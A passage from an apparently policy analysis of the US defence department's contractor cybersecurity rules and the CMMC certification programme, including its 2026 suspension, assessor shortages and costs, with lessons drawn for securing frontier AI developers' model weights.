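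Revision 3 adds families of requirements on planning, buying systems and managing suppliers. It also clearly marks the values it leaves open and lets agencies set them. The department published its preferred values in April 2025, but contractors do not have to use them while the clause requires Revision 2.

Switching also becomes harder as more people train on the old text. The bodies that run the certification programme told GAO, Congress's audit office, that they might need up to a year to update their courses and exams after the department finished new rules and guidance.

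Even so, the old edition was probably not the main weakness. Revision 2 already requires multifactor login and prompt repair of known flaws, which auditors found missing. Requiring Revision 3 by law would have done little to improve security at a contractor that had not implemented Revision 2.

### The certification programme

The 2019 audit helped persuade the department to stop relying on contractors' word. In 2020 it set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which a company has to show the required level of security before it can win a contract. Companies complained that the first version was complex and expensive, and the department simplified it in rules that it completed in 2024. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels:

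| Level | Information | Requirements | Assessment under the 2024 rules | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information | 15 basic ones | Self-assessment every year | Unchanged |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | The 110 in SP 800-171 | Every three years, by an outside firm if the information is defence-related | Self-assessment only |
| 3 | The most critical controlled information | The same 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | By government assessors every three years | Suspended |

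A company also has to affirm each year that it still complies. At Level 2 it can receive a conditional status with some requirements unmet, but it has to close the gaps within 180 days.

The department planned to introduce CMMC in four phases over three years. According to SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC* (2026), Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 with self-assessments. Phase 2 was to begin on 10 November 2026 with outside assessments.

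There were far too few assessors to meet the demand. GAO counted 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. The department had estimated that about 77,000 companies would eventually need an outside assessment every three years, or roughly 25,700 a year. Each firm would have had to complete about 280 a year, more than one every working day. Because an assessment team needs at least two certified assessors, each assessor would have had to join about 80 teams a year. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) quotes experts who thought the programme needed thousands of assessors.

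GAO found that the department had not assessed this risk or documented a plan for it. Officials said that they did not control the number of private assessors and could waive the assessments if necessary. GAO replied that frequent waivers could undermine the programme, whose purpose was to verify compliance. GAO relied on planning documents and interviews and did not test contractors' systems, so its findings are good evidence about the assessor shortage but not about whether contractors had become more secure.

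The other problem was cost. In 2021 the department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. The Small Business Administration estimated that outside certification could cost a small firm about $593,800, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). The two estimates probably cover different costs. The department's excludes controls that contractors should already have had, while the Small Business Administration's may include preparation.

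The department suspended Phase 2 on 13 July 2026, four months before it was due to begin. The Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) attributes the suspension to the cost to small businesses and the lack of assessors. Contracting officers had to remove the affected requirements from solicitations and existing contracts. SP 800-171 remained compulsory, and the Department of War's *About CMMC* states that the department will enforce it through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments". McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) notes that contractors still face liability under the False Claims Act.

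A task force with leaders from the department, the Small Business Administration and the White House then reviewed the whole programme, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that over half of the respondents supported the pause (Harper, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, 2026). That is unsurprising, because the department was asking the companies that would have had to pay. The assessment firms asked how anyone would now prove that contractors were complying.

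Davies also criticised CMMC for checking security at a single point in time, when attackers keep changing their methods. This is a fair objection to an assessment every three years. But Level 2 self-assessments also take place every three years, so suspending outside assessments does not solve the problem. Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that the department should not loosen the standard now.

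Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to deal with the programme's problems.

### How this compares with RAND's four elements

In a RAND study of seven US security regimes, Mitch and colleagues identified four elements that such a regime needs: capable leadership and institutions, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. If one is weak, fewer companies comply and more gaps remain. They reached this view from case studies and interviews rather than by measuring break-ins.

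The US Department of Defense had detailed requirements from the start. It also had strong legal tools, since it could refuse to award a contract and the Justice Department could sue for fraud. But it lacked a way to verify compliance, which also weakened enforcement, because the government could rarely punish a false claim of compliance unless an insider reported it. When the department tried to add verification, it did not have enough assessors.

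RAND also recommends that requirements be proportionate to a company's risk and resources. CMMC's levels depend on the sensitivity of the information, not the size of the company, so a machine shop with 20 employees and a few controlled drawings has to meet the same 110 requirements as a large weapons manufacturer. About three-quarters of defence contractors are small businesses, so problems were predictable.

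Mitch and colleagues compare three regimes for AI and a fourth option, self-regulation with government help. One regime would authorise developers to sell to the federal government if they met security standards, much as in defence contracting. RAND rates it medium for both the security achieved and the likelihood of compliance. A law binding every high-risk developer gets a high rating on both but would burden industry more.

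These ratings are judgements, and the defence record neither confirms nor refutes them. RAND's version of federal authorisation includes regular outside audits. The department planned such audits but suspended them before they became a general requirement. Even a medium rating seems too high for a regime based mainly on self-assessment.

### Did thefts fall?

The audits, scores and settlements concern whether contractors had the required controls. They do not show whether the clause prevented any thefts.

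The inspector general's 2019 report counts security incidents, which is the closest it comes to measuring theft. From March 2015 to June 2018, 126 contractors reported 248 incidents to the department. These ranged from stolen laptops to hackers copying data, so many were probably minor. The count also depends on what companies notice. A contractor with no logs may report no incidents, and installing better monitoring may increase its reports even as it loses less data.

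The Navy contractor's loss in early 2018 came just after the deadline for implementing SP 800-171, but it does not settle the question either, because public accounts do not establish whether the contractor had implemented all 110 requirements or ignored them. The theft would be evidence against the standard in the first case and against the department's enforcement in the second.

A better test would compare similar contractors with and without outside certification, and have investigators look for intrusions in both. CMMC's phases might have made this possible, because some companies would have needed certificates before others. In 2021, GAO recommended that the department develop measures of CMMC's results. The department did so, but GAO's 2026 report contains no figures on whether thefts had fallen.

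The department still seems unsure which requirements work. In a July 2026 request for comments, it asked contractors which controls in SP 800-171 had produced tangible security gains, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). By then the clause had been compulsory for nearly ten years. There are good technical reasons to think that multifactor login and prompt updates stop some attackers, but nobody has shown how many thefts the clause as a whole prevented.

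### What carries over to frontier developers

Most of the practical problems that stopped CMMC would not arise with frontier AI. The department has about 200,000 contractors, while only a handful of companies train the most capable models. If ten developers each needed an outside assessment every year, a few teams could do all of them. But the teams would be harder to staff, because someone who can check an office network may know little about a cluster of accelerators. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 present the same staffing problem on a small scale.

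Cost also matters much less for frontier developers. The $593,800 that might drive a small manufacturer out of defence work is about 0.12% of the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53. Protecting model weights against state hackers would cost far more, but the fact that small firms can't afford a basic assessment is a poor argument against requiring one from a frontier developer.

Model weights are also easier to identify than controlled unclassified information. Contractors complained that they could not always tell what they had to protect because government offices marked documents inconsistently. A law can define weights in a sentence or two. The developer would still have to track every copy, and an assessor would have to check that the developer's list of systems was complete.

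Contracting would be a weak way to impose the duty. A developer could avoid it by declining government work. Even a developer that sells to the Defense Department would usually not have to protect its weights under the clause, because controlled unclassified information generally excludes what a company created for itself and keeps on its own systems. The developer would have to secure the department's documents but could keep its weights on a less protected network. The department could write a special clause about weights, or Congress could impose the duty by statute.

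The False Claims Act has the same gap. It covers false claims for government money, so it offers no remedy against a developer that lies about its security but receives no such money. State frontier AI laws partly fill this gap by penalising false statements about a developer's framework. But four of the five settlements above were larger than California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which is also much less of a deterrent to a company with billions in revenue. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers from retaliation but doesn't offer them a share of the penalty. All five settlements depended on insiders, so a legislature that wanted similar results might consider adding a reward.

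When a spy steals a weapon design from a contractor, much of the harm falls on the military, whereas an AI developer whose model weights are stolen loses its own product. Developers should therefore be willing to spend more on security than contractors are, though still less than the public would want. They may not neglect their defences as badly as the audited contractors did.

Self-assessment is still a poor basis for enforcement. A developer's engineers could honestly overestimate their security, or their managers could prefer not to look too closely. MORSECORP's scores suggest that a company's self-assessment can be substantially wrong. A written standard gives outsiders something to check against, but the department had the standard for years without having outsiders check compliance.

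A law for frontier developers would also need protection against the kind of pressure that led to the suspension. The department wanted more suppliers and faster production, and outside assessments hindered both. A government that relied on two or three developers for its best models might be even more reluctant to act against one of them, because it could replace a small contractor that failed an assessment but might have no good substitute for a frontier model. Publishing a summary of each assessment would at least make it harder for officials to ignore a bad result quietly.

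The department's order postponed the move to Revision 3 without setting an end date, so nothing forced the department to decide when contractors would switch. If a law lets an agency postpone a new edition, the postponement should have an end date.
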